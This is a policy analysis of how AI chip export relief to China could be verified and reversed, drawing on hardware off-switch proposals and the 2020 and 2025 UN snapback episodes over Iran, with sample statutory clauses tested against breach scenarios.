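AI agreements may be partly verifiable even if an inspector can't tell what a chip is computing, because the most powerful models need thousands of chips in large buildings with conspicuous cooling equipment. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), even secret government programmes will probably have bought their chips through channels that leave records.

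Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) tested the limits of this argument in *How to Catch a GPU*. A site with 10,000 H100s or H200s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. One satellite-image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

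A site with 29,000 H200s, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, is still visible from space. But a year later, 4,900 to 9,800 chips might be enough for the same result, and a site that small might escape notice. Owners can also disguise a building. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites near the upper end would be hard to hide.

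Sales records provide a further check. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is enough for many hidden data centres, which is a reason to start a chip registry with new sales, while the sellers still know who the buyers are.

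The reply therefore works best for training limits set near the current frontier and checked soon after a sale. It helps little with a ban on military use, because an army could run a copy of a civilian model on a few hundred chips.

### Chips whose permission runs out

The seller could build an expiry date into the chip instead of monitoring its owner, an approach engineers call offline licensing. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version. A regulator issues a digital file that allows one named chip to run for a set number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. When the chip starts up, its built-in software checks the regulator's signature and confirms that the file hasn't been used before. The chip then counts down its allowance and stops at zero unless the owner has supplied another licence.

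Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. The H200 runs at up to about two billion cycles a second, so the licence would last just under six days at that speed. A 90-day licence would need about 1.6 × 10^16 cycles. The chip must also keep a permanent record of used licences, which may have room for only tens or hundreds. A chip with room for 100 and a five-year life could receive a new licence every 18 days on average.

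Petrie estimated in 2024 that a rough version would take three months to develop and a sturdier one six. The H100 already seemed to have the necessary security features, so an update might even reach chips already sold. Someone with the right equipment could still tamper with individual chips, though doing so to thousands would be hard. For better protection, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits across each future chip, with every circuit checking for permission separately. Ten thousand of these circuits would use up to 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H200.

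The regulator would learn which company owned each chip and, if it asked, where the chip was and what it was for. It would not see the models. An expiring licence doesn't prove anything about the owner's conduct, but it gives the regulator regular chances to ask for proof. A smuggled chip would stop working once its last licence ran out, unless the smuggler could deceive the regulator.

This would build the default at expiry into the hardware, so that a chip stops working if nobody acts. Who benefits depends on who can sign. If only Washington holds the key, it can shut down Chinese data centres by doing nothing. If both governments have to sign, each has a veto. If either signature is enough, Beijing can renew the licences forever, which ends the control. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from a fraction of several approved regulators, such as two-thirds, which would leave the decision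 with a third party when the two governments disagree. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of a similar scheme for jointly approving training runs, and lists as an open question what should happen when one signatory doesn't respond.

Expiring licences would ease one side of the commitment problem, because the United States could in effect take back chips it had sold, though not the models that China had already trained on them. They would worsen the other side, because a Chinese company would be buying hardware that a foreign government could switch off. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over much vaguer suspicions about the H20. Nvidia says it wants "no kill switches" in its chips. The Chip Security Act would not require them, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill and points to a clause that rules out that reading.

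Petrie expects that manufacturers might accept an off-switch if it let them sell chips that the rules would otherwise ban. Chinese buyers might also accept one to get a Blackwell chip, which has no Chinese equivalent. They have much less reason to accept one in an H200, which they can already buy without it.

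## Restoring the control after a breach

If a buyer breaks its promises, the seller's government can refuse further sales and try to make the delivered chips less useful, but it can't take them back, and chips without an off-switch will keep working. The UN arms embargo on Iran is a fair guide to what restoring a legal ban can achieve in that situation. The embargo returned in September 2025, five years after it lapsed, but Russia and China have refused to recognise it.

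### Thirty days from complaint to sanctions

Under Resolution 2231, any state taking part in the nuclear deal could start snapback by notifying the Security Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal. The state needed no finding from the IAEA and no support from another government, and the drafters left "significant" undefined. The notice started a 30-day countdown. The table follows the full text in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) and adds the dates from 2025.

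| Day | What the resolution required | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A participant notifies the Council | Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August |
| 10 | If no member has proposed a draft to keep the sanctions lifted, the Council's president must do so | South Korea, which held the presidency in September, put forward the draft |
| By day 30 | The Council votes on that draft | It rejected the draft on 19 September |
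| End of day 30 | The old sanctions return at midnight GMT unless the Council has adopted the draft | They returned as 27 September ended, which was 8 pm in New York |

The Security Council voted on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted. The draft needed nine votes and no veto to pass, so the United States, Britain or France could bring the sanctions back by vetoing it. Russia or China could have blocked a resolution to restore the sanctions, but vetoing this one would only have ended the relief they wanted to keep.

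Iran could prevent the restoration in two ways during the 30 days. It could persuade the Council to adopt the draft, or it could satisfy the complaining government, which could then tell the Council that the issue was resolved. Satisfying the inspectors alone would not prevent the restoration.

The six earlier resolutions could only be restored together. Restoration revived them as they had stood before July 2015 and cancelled the expiry dates negotiated in Vienna. The arms embargo therefore came back without an end date, and any permanent member can now block its removal.

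The resolution also let companies continue contracts signed before the sanctions returned, but only if the work was consistent with both the deal and the old resolutions. Suppose that in 2023, when no UN rule forbade it, Russia had signed a contract to sell Iran fighter jets. Russia would face no penalty for jets it delivered before the sanctions returned, but it could not lawfully deliver the rest, because Resolution 1929 bans the sale of combat aircraft. Governments were also supposed to make sure that Iran couldn't claim compensation for contracts that the sanctions had stopped.

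### The American attempt in 2020

The United States was the first to try to use snapback. It gave notice on 20 August 2020, six days after the Council refused to extend the arms restrictions. It had left the nuclear deal two years earlier, but argued that it was still a "participant" because paragraph 10 of the resolution lists the United States by name and nobody had amended the list.

Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, arguing that a government could not abandon a deal and keep the power to punish others for breaking it. Indonesia held the presidency in August and Niger in September, and neither put forward the draft resolution that paragraph 11 calls for, so the Council never voted. Washington replied that the sanctions returned if the Council did not adopt such a resolution, and announced on 19 September that they were back in force. The UN Secretariat did nothing to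 restore them, and almost no other government acted on the announcement.

The American argument had some support in the text, but the drafters had not named anyone to decide whether a notice was valid. That decision fell to whichever country held the Security Council presidency that month, and then to each government for itself.

### The European notice of 2025

Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal, which made their position much stronger. But their power to use snapback would expire with the resolution on 18 October 2025, and because the procedure took 30 days, they had to give notice by mid-September. Russia was also due to take over the Council presidency in October. Inspectors had lost access to Iran's enriched uranium that June, which gave the Europeans reason enough to act. But they had not used snapback during six years of Iranian breaches, so the deadline probably explains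 why they acted in August.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom offered to extend the resolution if Iran let inspectors in, disclosed where its highly enriched uranium was, and opened direct nuclear talks with the United States, according to CFR's *Sanctions Snapback on Iran* (2025). Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September that, according to Russia, covered every nuclear facility in the country. France replied that Iran had still not accounted for about 450 kg of enriched uranium, and called doing so "a minimal demand". Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that Washington had wanted the entire stockpile in return for a three-month delay.

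The first vote, on 19 September, was four in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) explains that a week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal and the resolution until 18 April 2026, which would have delayed snapback. The proposal failed by the same vote, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). Slovenia and Sierra Leone said they might have wanted more time for diplomacy, but only with precise conditions for Iran to meet.

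Both drafts would have failed even if no country had a veto. Voting on whether to continue relief, rather than on whether to restore sanctions, still decided the outcome. Nine members opposed relief, and a resolution needs at least nine votes to pass, so a motion to restore the sanctions might have had just enough support, but Russia or China would then have vetoed it.

Russia and China dispute that the procedure was lawful. Russia called the Europeans "chronic violators" of the deal. *UN Security Council fails to extend Iran sanctions relief* (2025), from China's state broadcaster CGTN, carried the argument that they had skipped the deal's 35-day dispute procedure. Britain answered that the resolution required only a participant's notice. Britain was right about the resolution's wording, since paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to use the dispute procedure first. The deal is less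 helpful to the Europeans, because under it a complaining state is expected to describe its efforts to exhaust that procedure. They had started the procedure in January 2020 and could argue that five years was long enough. A drafter can avoid this dispute by putting the conditions for a valid notice in one document.

This time the UN Secretariat accepted the notice. It treated the sanctions as restored from 27 September and put the sanctions committee's website and blacklist back online.

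### A monitoring panel with no members

The UN sanctions formally returned in full. *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme* (Nichols, 2025) lists an arms embargo, bans on enrichment and on work on nuclear-capable missiles, asset freezes, travel bans and the power to seize prohibited cargo. The European Union restored its own economic sanctions within two days. In November 2025 the United States blacklisted 32 people and companies in Iran, China, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, India and elsewhere, and said it was supporting the UN measures (*Disrupting Iran’s Transnational Ballistic Missile and UAV Procurement Networks*, Iran Watch, 2025).

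The UN's own enforcement never started. Snapback revived a panel of experts to investigate violations, but the Council has to agree on the panel's members by consensus, and it never approved the candidates the Secretary-General proposed. By June 2026 the sanctions committee was struggling to function. The United States said that two members were blocking the committee's regular 90-day report, and Liberia proposed that UN staff write temporary reports instead, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. In September the IAEA referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years, but the committee that should have followed up was paralysed (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*).

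The panel's mandate also had an end date, 26 September 2026. On 17 September eleven members voted to extend it for a year, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The two vetoes ended the mandate (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The 2015 drafters had protected the sanctions from a veto, but the revived panel still needed an ordinary renewal, which could be vetoed. Russia had ended the North Korea panel with a veto two years earlier.

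Russia maintains there is nothing to monitor, because Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and the Council has finished with the subject. After the veto, the United States said it would focus on getting the committee a chair and an updated blacklist (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). By 1 October it was also pushing for a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). The likely model is the team the United States and ten other countries set up in 2024 to watch North Korea. Such a team can publish evidence, but Russia and China don't have to answer its questions.

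### Arms deals since the embargo returned

Several reports from 2026 describe trade that the embargo should have stopped, though few of them prove a breach.

The clearest case is shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. The U.S. Treasury said in June that an Iranian procurement body had tried to buy them from China. In late July the Ukrainian news agency UNN, citing Reuters, reported that Iran was buying 300–400 Chinese missile systems for $60–70 million and expected them within weeks. The plan was to send them through Pakistan, which denied involvement. The gap that let Iran buy the S-300 does not apply to these missiles, because the UN arms register has included them since 2003, so a completed sale would break the embargo.

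A larger trade in components is harder to classify. China sent Iran's Defence Ministry about 1,300 air shipments of parts with possible uses in drones and missiles in the first half of 2026, according to Iranian customs records reviewed by the Wall Street Journal (summarised in The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year*). One Iranian airline had four flights a week from China in early March and about 27 a week by late April. The cargo included GPS devices and electric motors, which are also ordinary commercial goods, so some of it may have been legal under the UN rules. China says it strictly controls such exports. NBC reported in August that Russia was shipping TNT and drone components to Iran across the Caspian Sea, according to The Yeshiva World's *RUSSIA ARMS IRAN*.

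Other reported deals may predate the return of the UN arms embargo in late September 2025. In November 2026 the Financial Times described a Russian order to supply Iran with 90 missile launchers, but the production schedule it cited was for 2024 and 2025. The same week, an Iranian military spokesman said that Su-35 fighters had been close to delivery before the war began and would arrive after it ended (The Jerusalem Post's *US sanctions three over Iran air defenses*).

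It is hard to tell how much the embargo has hurt Iran, because the country has been at war with the United States and Israel since the end of February 2026. An American naval blockade now stops far more cargo than any UN committee could. Talks through Qatar ended in early November without a breakthrough, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026), and at the start of December President Trump said "we don't think we need an agreement any longer" (Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026)). If the Su-35s are late, the war explains the delay at least as well as the embargo does.

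The embargo probably most affects companies and banks in countries that accept it, such as members of the European Union. But the EU had never dropped its own arms embargo, and Russia and China, the most important suppliers, deny that the UN ban is in force.

The restored sanctions also make peace harder to negotiate. When the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026, Washington could promise to lift its own sanctions but not the UN's. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) points out that relief from the UN sanctions has to go through a divided Security Council. Snapback made it easy for three governments to restore these sanctions but included no easy way to lift them.

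### BIS can reimpose a rule within days

The United States can restore a chip control through a simpler procedure. BIS can change its regulations without public comment, and it can suspend or revoke an export licence without notice. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had made the chip for that market, and it took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

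Restoration can be automatic. The suspended Affiliates Rule, for example, will return if BIS does not extend the suspension. No foreign government can veto a BIS rule.

BIS has to decide what happens to chips on their way to the buyer. It often lets shipments already in transit arrive under the old rules, for much the same reason that Resolution 2231 protected earlier contracts. For ordinary goods, this is fair to the carrier and does little harm. After a serious breach, it could give the buyer another batch of chips, so a clause on chip sales should let BIS recall anything that hasn't reached the customer. Holding the buyer's payment in escrow until delivery can also help, because then neither the exporter nor the carrier has a reason to hurry.

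A waiting period would be a bigger mistake. When the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, Japan took until the following July to bring in matching rules, and the Netherlands took until September. China used the time to stock up. China's share of equipment sales at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. A 30-day wait like the one for Iran would let a chip buyer do the same. Sales should stop on the day of the notice, and any argument about whether it was justified can follow.

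### Delivered chips last for years

Stopping sales does nothing to the chips already in China, and how long those last depends on how often they fail. The American supercomputing centre that Avellar and Grunewald cite replaced about 0.45% of its Nvidia chips a year. Large training runs are harder on the hardware. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported roughly 200 failures of chips or their memory in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. If every failure had permanently disabled a chip, that would be about 8% a year, but the true rate was probably lower.

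chips still working = chips delivered × (1 − annual failure rate)^(years)

In early November, 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Between 395,000 and 587,000 of them would still work after five years if none were replaced. The lower number could carry out 13 separate 100-day training runs at once, each using 10^26 operations.

Those chips also show the limits of law. US rules cover transfers within a foreign country, so BIS could forbid the owners to move them from Hong Kong to the mainland, but only Chinese and Hong Kong officials could physically stop the shipments.

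Completed training is even harder to reverse. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015 under the nuclear deal, but a government that hands over a trained model may have kept a copy, and no inspector can prove otherwise. The engineers also keep what they learned from the training run. European governments made a similar complaint about Iran's work on advanced centrifuges, because destroying the machines would not remove the knowledge of how to build them.

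The damage from one forbidden training run shrinks with time in one respect. If the computation needed for a given result falls three- to sixfold a year, China could soon have produced the same model with chips it already had. The breach therefore gives China the model perhaps a year or two early. That may be tolerable if Washington mainly wants to preserve a lead, but not if it fears what a particular model could do as soon as it is finished.

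### What leverage remains after delivery

Withholding spare parts is the traditional way to restore control after a breach, but it is a weak one for AI chips. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran before the 1979 revolution and then cut off the parts. Iran stripped some of the aircraft to repair others, smuggled in components and made its own, and a few were still flying four decades later. A parts cutoff would do less to AI chips, because an accelerator has almost no moving parts beyond its cooling system, while a fighter has thousands of parts that wear out. A data centre can also move work from a failed chip to a working one in minutes.

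Controls are easier to restore on chipmaking machines than on chips, because the machines need constant adjustment by the manufacturer's own engineers. When the October 2022 rules restricted what Americans could do for advanced Chinese factories, US toolmakers suspended support at the memory maker YMTC within days. A bargain that eased controls on equipment would therefore leave Washington with more leverage after delivery than one that eased controls on chips, but it would also do more to make China self-sufficient.

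Nvidia could stop supporting its software in China. Owners would lose security fixes, technical help and early support for new techniques. But anyone can download the drivers, the copies already installed would keep working, and China's leading AI companies have engineers who can write low-level code for Nvidia chips. Withdrawing support would therefore slow a strong developer somewhat and might seriously hurt a weak one. It would also encourage everyone in China to write for Huawei's chips instead, which is the outcome Nvidia most fears.

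**Remote access** is much stronger because the chips never leave the reach of a friendly government. An operator in Norway or Singapore can close a customer's account the same day. With such a cut-off, the number of chips a customer can safely use depends on how quickly the authorities respond:

largest safe allowance = training limit ÷ (operations per chip per day × days to detect and respond)

With a limit of 10^26 operations and a response time of 90 days, a customer could use about 33,000 H200s without being able to finish a forbidden run. With a response time of 30 days, the customer could use about 98,000. By the same calculation, no number of chips in China is safe, because the customer can finish the run after sales have stopped.

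The cut-off has to come before the customer downloads the result. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in under 15 minutes. Operators may be slow to act against a customer as important as ByteDance's subsidiary is to Nscale, so a regulator should decide when to close such an account.

The reported terms of the H200 licences already require most of the chips that each Chinese company may buy to stay outside the mainland. For a drafter who wants relief to be reversible, that condition is more useful than a longer list of promises from the buyer.

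**Staged shipments** work through the buyer's hopes for the next batch. Suppose the United States sells one batch a year and there is a fixed chance each year that it continues to do so. Then:

expected further batches = chance of continuing ÷ (1 − chance of continuing)

If each batch has an 80% chance of being followed by another, a buyer that follows the rules can expect four more, and breaking them makes sense only if the gain is worth more than four batches. At 50%, the buyer can expect one more. Washington therefore loses leverage whenever China believes that sales will stop regardless of how it behaves. It also loses leverage as a programme with a fixed last shipment nears its end, because the buyer has fewer shipments left to lose. It is better to keep shipments open-ended and subject to renewal.

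Only a hardware licence, which lets a chip run for a limited time and then stops it, could disable chips already in a Chinese data centre. With such a licence, restoring the control would stop those chips within days or weeks, rather than being only a legal announcement. But the technology exists only as a design, and China would have to agree to it before the sale.

### Why suppliers must act together

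The United States could restore a ban on AI accelerators almost alone, because American companies design all the leading ones outside China. It would need other governments' help to restore nearly every other control. South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, Dutch and Japanese companies make essential chipmaking machines, and Taiwan's TSMC could make chips for Chinese designers. If Washington cut off Nvidia's chips after a breach while others eased their own controls, China could use the extra memory and machines in Huawei's production. Most data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely are in third countries, whose police and courts would have to support a cut-off.

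During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, and a lapse by one member could undermine the controls of all. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg evaded the controls and supplied the Soviet Union with computer-guided machines for shaping submarine propellers. By the time the American government found out, the machines had been in use for years. Congress punished both companies in 1988, but the penalties could not reverse any quieting of Soviet submarines that the machines had made possible. Experts still disagree about how much the machines contributed, since the submarines were already getting quieter.

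Of the two attempts at snapback, only the second, which was joint, united the governments that might have enforced it. In 2020 the United States acted alone, and European governments carried on as before. In 2025 three European governments gave the notice, the United States supported them, and the whole EU restored sanctions within two days. Neither attempt changed Russia's or China's position.

For chips, the supplier governments should agree before the first sale on a common list of goods to cut off after a breach, a deadline in days for doing so, and a promise not to fill orders that another member has refused. The agreement can be short. Each government also needs the domestic power to act on a notice at once, or its companies will keep selling for months before the restrictions take effect, as ASML did in 2023.

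### A trigger that one party can pull

A single-party trigger is quick and hard to block, which is why the Americans and Europeans wanted one in 2015. It is also easy to misuse, because a government that holds it can demand more than compliance. In 2025, for example, the Europeans' third condition was direct talks with Washington, which the deal did not require of Iran. The Europeans could reply that they were offering Iran extra time and were free to attach conditions to it.

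Beijing has reason to expect the same over chips. In May 2025 Washington cut off China's access to chip-design software because of a dispute about rare earths, which was unrelated to how China was using the software. If BIS alone could declare a breach, China would expect it to declare one during the next trade dispute. By the calculation above, each unfounded declaration reduces the number of future batches a buyer can expect, and so weakens the buyer's incentive to comply.

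Restoring a control also has a drawback for the side that does it. Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop honouring the deal. A Chinese buyer that lost its chip supply would probably stop admitting inspectors, just when Washington most wanted to know how the buyer was using the chips it already had. And because UN snapback restored everything at once, the Europeans held back from using it for years while Iran's breaches grew. Smaller penalties would have been easier to use early. For chips, penalties could start with a pause in one company's deliveries, then move to a lower quota, and extend to a ban on the whole country only for the most serious breaches.

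Requiring two parties to agree before restoring the control would reduce abuse, but it would give China a veto if China were one of the two. The better safeguard is to limit what one government can do alone. Any supplier should be able to stop the next shipment by itself, for perhaps 60 days, because a mistaken pause can be reversed, unlike a mistaken delivery. A longer pause should require either a report from inspectors of missing chips or refused visits, or the agreement of a second supplier. A supplier that has stopped meeting its own obligations should lose the right to give notice, and the agreement should name who decides whether it has. The right should last as long as the chips do, so that no government restores the control merely because it is about to lose the right to do so.

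## A sample expiry clause tested on five cases

A drafter has to put the date, the condition, the certifier and the route back to restriction into a few sentences of law. The two clauses below are illustrations and don't come from any bill. Clause A copies the arms paragraphs of the Iran resolution, including their closing phrase, "whichever is earlier", which the Permanent Mission of Iran to the UN in Vienna quoted in its note on the 2020 lapse. Clause B requires both a minimum term and good conduct, and releases chips a year at a time.

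> **Clause A (illustration)**
>
> BIS shall refuse every licence to export a covered chip to China. This duty ends five years after it takes effect, or when the inspectors report that China meets the standard in the annex, whichever is earlier.

> **Clause B (illustration)**
>
> 1. BIS shall refuse every licence to export a covered chip to China until two years have passed and the inspectors have reported that China meets the standard in the annex.
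> 2. BIS may then license exports for 12 months, up to 790 million TPP in any month.
> 3. The permission ends after 12 months. BIS may grant another only if the inspectors again report that China meets the standard.
> 4. The permission ends at once if the inspectors report a failure, or have had no access to a listed site for 60 days. BIS shall then cancel unused licences and recall chips that have not reached their buyers.
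> 5. If the inspectors miss a reporting deadline, the duty to refuse continues or returns, and each house of Congress shall vote within 30 days on whether to lift it.

In both clauses, the inspectors are career BIS staff who report only facts. The annex would set a standard they can apply today. Owners would have to admit inspectors without notice and account within 30 days for any listed chip the inspectors can't find. The annex would leave out military use, which nobody can yet check. The inspectors would also need chips to inspect before the first sale under either clause, and could start with the H200s that Chinese companies received in 2026.

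Clause B sets its limit in TPP because a limit on the number of chips would let buyers fill the quota with more powerful ones. BIS also set a limit in TPP in the AI Diffusion Rule, which allowed a country in the middle tier to import 790 million TPP over a set period. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates that to roughly 50,000 high-end chips and notes that a government could double its quota by making certain commitments. China was never eligible for this quota, but Clause B would give it the same 790 million TPP every month, which a cautious drafter may find too generous.

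### How many chips can't be recalled

If a buyer breaks the rules, chips keep arriving until someone notices and stops the shipments:

chips beyond recall = monthly deliveries × months needed to detect and respond

At 50,000 H200s a month, a seven-month delay would let through 350,000 chips that could not be recovered. This assumes that detecting the breach takes six months and stopping the shipments takes one more.

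The delivery rate is also assumed and is probably about twice the recent pace. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, or about 27,000 a month.

This estimate is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, which would have cost $18 billion at the same price. The chips are unlikely to date from earlier quarters, because BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).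 It may include chips that Nvidia recorded as sales elsewhere, or it may be too high.

An H200 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. If 350,000 of them reach 40% of that speed, close to what Meta reported for its Llama 3 models, then:

350,000 chips × 10^15 operations × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 operations a day

10^26 ÷ (1.2 × 10^25) ≈ 8 days

No developer is known to have run 350,000 chips as one system, so eight days is a lower limit. The same chips, split into 12 groups, could complete 12 such training runs in about 100 days.

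A fleet of about 760 H200s, BIS's remote-access threshold, would need over ten years for one run. At the sixfold rate of algorithmic progress, the same fleet could match that run's result in about 15 weeks by the time Clause B first allows sales.

The table varies the delivery rate and the delay. The lowest rate is well below the recent pace, and the highest corresponds to exports of three million H200s a year. The two-month delay is the time Clause B allows for a loss of access. The 24-month delay is about as long as the Megaspeed investigation had run, without a published finding, by November 2026. The figures in brackets show how long each fleet would take to perform 10^26 operations.

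| Deliveries a month | 2 months to detect and respond | 7 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,000 chips (145 days) | 70,000 (41 days) | 240,000 (12 days) |
| 50,000 | 100,000 (29 days) | 350,000 (8 days) | 1,200,000 (2.4 days) |
| 250,000 | 500,000 (6 days) | 1,750,000 (1.7 days) | 6,000,000 (12 hours) |

Halving either the delivery rate or the delay halves the loss, but the delivery rate matters more in practice because it can vary more, by a factor of 25 in this table against 12 for the delay. At 10,000 chips a month, inspectors who take two years allow a loss of 240,000 chips, less than half the 500,000 lost in two months at 250,000 a month. A drafter can also set the delivery rate in the text, whereas the delay depends partly on how well the buyer hides the breach. Clause A doesn't limit deliveries, so once it lapses even the loss in the bottom row is possible.

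### What the two clauses do in each case

The cases below use 50,000 chips a month under both clauses, which makes Clause A look better than it is. They assume that the inspectors first report compliance in month 18, so sales begin immediately under Clause A and in month 24 under Clause B. The cases also assume that BIS has no other rule against these sales when Clause A ends, though it could write one.

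The totals count every chip delivered by the time shipments stop, including those that arrived before the breach, since BIS can't recall those either.

| Case | Clause A if nobody acts | Clause B if nobody acts | Chips beyond recall, A | Chips beyond recall, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady compliance, counted in month 60 | The restriction ends in month 60 | The restriction continues | 2,100,000 | 1,800,000 |
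| Slow breach from month 24 | Sales continue | The permission runs out at the end of its year | 1,500,000 | 600,000 to 1,200,000 |
| Sudden breach in month 30 | Sales continue | The permission runs out in month 36 | 700,000 | 350,000 |
| The United States abandons the deal in month 30 | Sales continue | The permission runs out in month 36 | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| Inspectors lose access in month 30 | Sales continue | The permission ends after 60 days | 950,000 | 400,000 |

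### Steady compliance

Under both clauses, a buyer benefits from good conduct only if the inspectors act. If they report in month 18, Clause A ends 42 months early and China receives 2.1 million chips by month 60. Under Clause B it receives 1.8 million, a seventh less, so an honest buyer loses fairly little by accepting annual checks.

If the inspectors never report, China still gets the chips in month 60 under Clause A, but may wait forever under Clause B. This is Clause B's worst result, because China could do everything required of it and get nothing. The vote in Congress helps only a little, since lifting the duty would still take a new law. The inspectors' budget would matter as much as the clause, because Congress could make the restriction permanent without openly saying so if it didn't fund them.

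Clause A has a different fault here. The restriction ends once the inspectors have reported, so China then has no further reason to let them in. After eighteen months of good conduct, China could buy chips without limit, with no check on what it did afterwards.

### A slow breach found late

Suppose a buyer starts moving a few chips at a time to a place its licence doesn't allow. It could make money by reselling some of its licensed chips. According to AsiaOne, by the end of October 2026 an eight-chip H200 server sold for more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial Chinese market, about three times its price a year earlier.

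Under Clause A, nobody is inspecting by then, so only intelligence, a tip or a criminal case can reveal the breach. If that takes 24 months, 1.2 million chips arrive in the meantime, on top of the 300,000 delivered earlier. BIS or Congress must then write a new rule.

Under Clause B, the inspectors must find any missing chips. If 600 of the first 600,000 are missing at the annual check, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including at least one of them. The inspectors would probably report compliance, BIS would grant a second year, and the total would reach 1.2 million chips before the next check. Clause B's default only protects against inspectors who fail to report, so it would not correct this mistake.

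More frequent checks are a cheap remedy. If 0.1% of the chips were missing throughout the year and inspectors checked 300 every month, they would have a 97% chance of discovering at least one missing chip by the end of the year. They would still have to allow for chips that honest owners had replaced.

### A sudden breach

Suppose that in month 30 the Chinese government openly assigns all the delivered chips to a military project. This would be obvious without inspectors, and BIS could stop sales within a month. Under Clause A, it would have to write a new rule to do so. Under Clause B, the inspectors would report a failure and the permission would end.

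A new rule might also exempt shipments already in transit. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's November 2026 rule does so for 30 days under certain conditions. If the response takes a month and shipments keep arriving for another month, 100,000 chips arrive under Clause A, on top of the 600,000 already there. Under Clause B, 50,000 arrive on top of the 300,000 already there, because BIS recalls shipments in transit.

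That difference has little practical value, because the larger fleet could perform 10^26 operations in about four days and the smaller one in about eight. To make a run of that size take more than 100 days, Washington would have to keep the total in China below about 29,000 H200s, and Clause B lets in that many within three weeks. Neither clause can deal with a sudden breach by stopping later shipments.

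Keeping the chips in data centres abroad would help, but the requirement to do so may not come from the American licences. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), relaying a Financial Times account, attributes the requirement to Beijing, which wants to support Chinese chipmakers. If that is right, Beijing can drop the requirement at any time, so a drafter who relies on it should write it into the clause.

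Beijing lets companies ship the chips to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border but part of China under US export rules. A clause that only required chips to stay "outside the mainland" would allow all 600,000 to remain in Hong Kong, within easy reach of the mainland.

### The United States abandons the deal

Clause A's wording protected Iran in the Security Council, where the United States couldn't change the date alone. It would protect China far less in an American law, because Congress could amend the clause and BIS could write a new restriction. But somebody in Washington would at least have to act openly, and if nobody did, sales would continue.

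Clause B is easier to abandon quietly. Under it, BIS "may" license exports, so it can refuse every application without breaking the law. An administration could also delay sending the inspectors until the reporting deadline had passed. A fairer version would require BIS to approve sales within the quota once the inspectors had reported compliance, unless the president published a reason for refusing. China's concessions could also expire on the same day as the permission, so that China would owe nothing after an American withdrawal. The two governments' concessions expire on the same day under the 2026 trade truce.

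The chips already delivered would stay in China, 600,000 under Clause A and 300,000 under Clause B. Beijing would probably expel any inspectors, so Washington would also be unable to monitor the chips.

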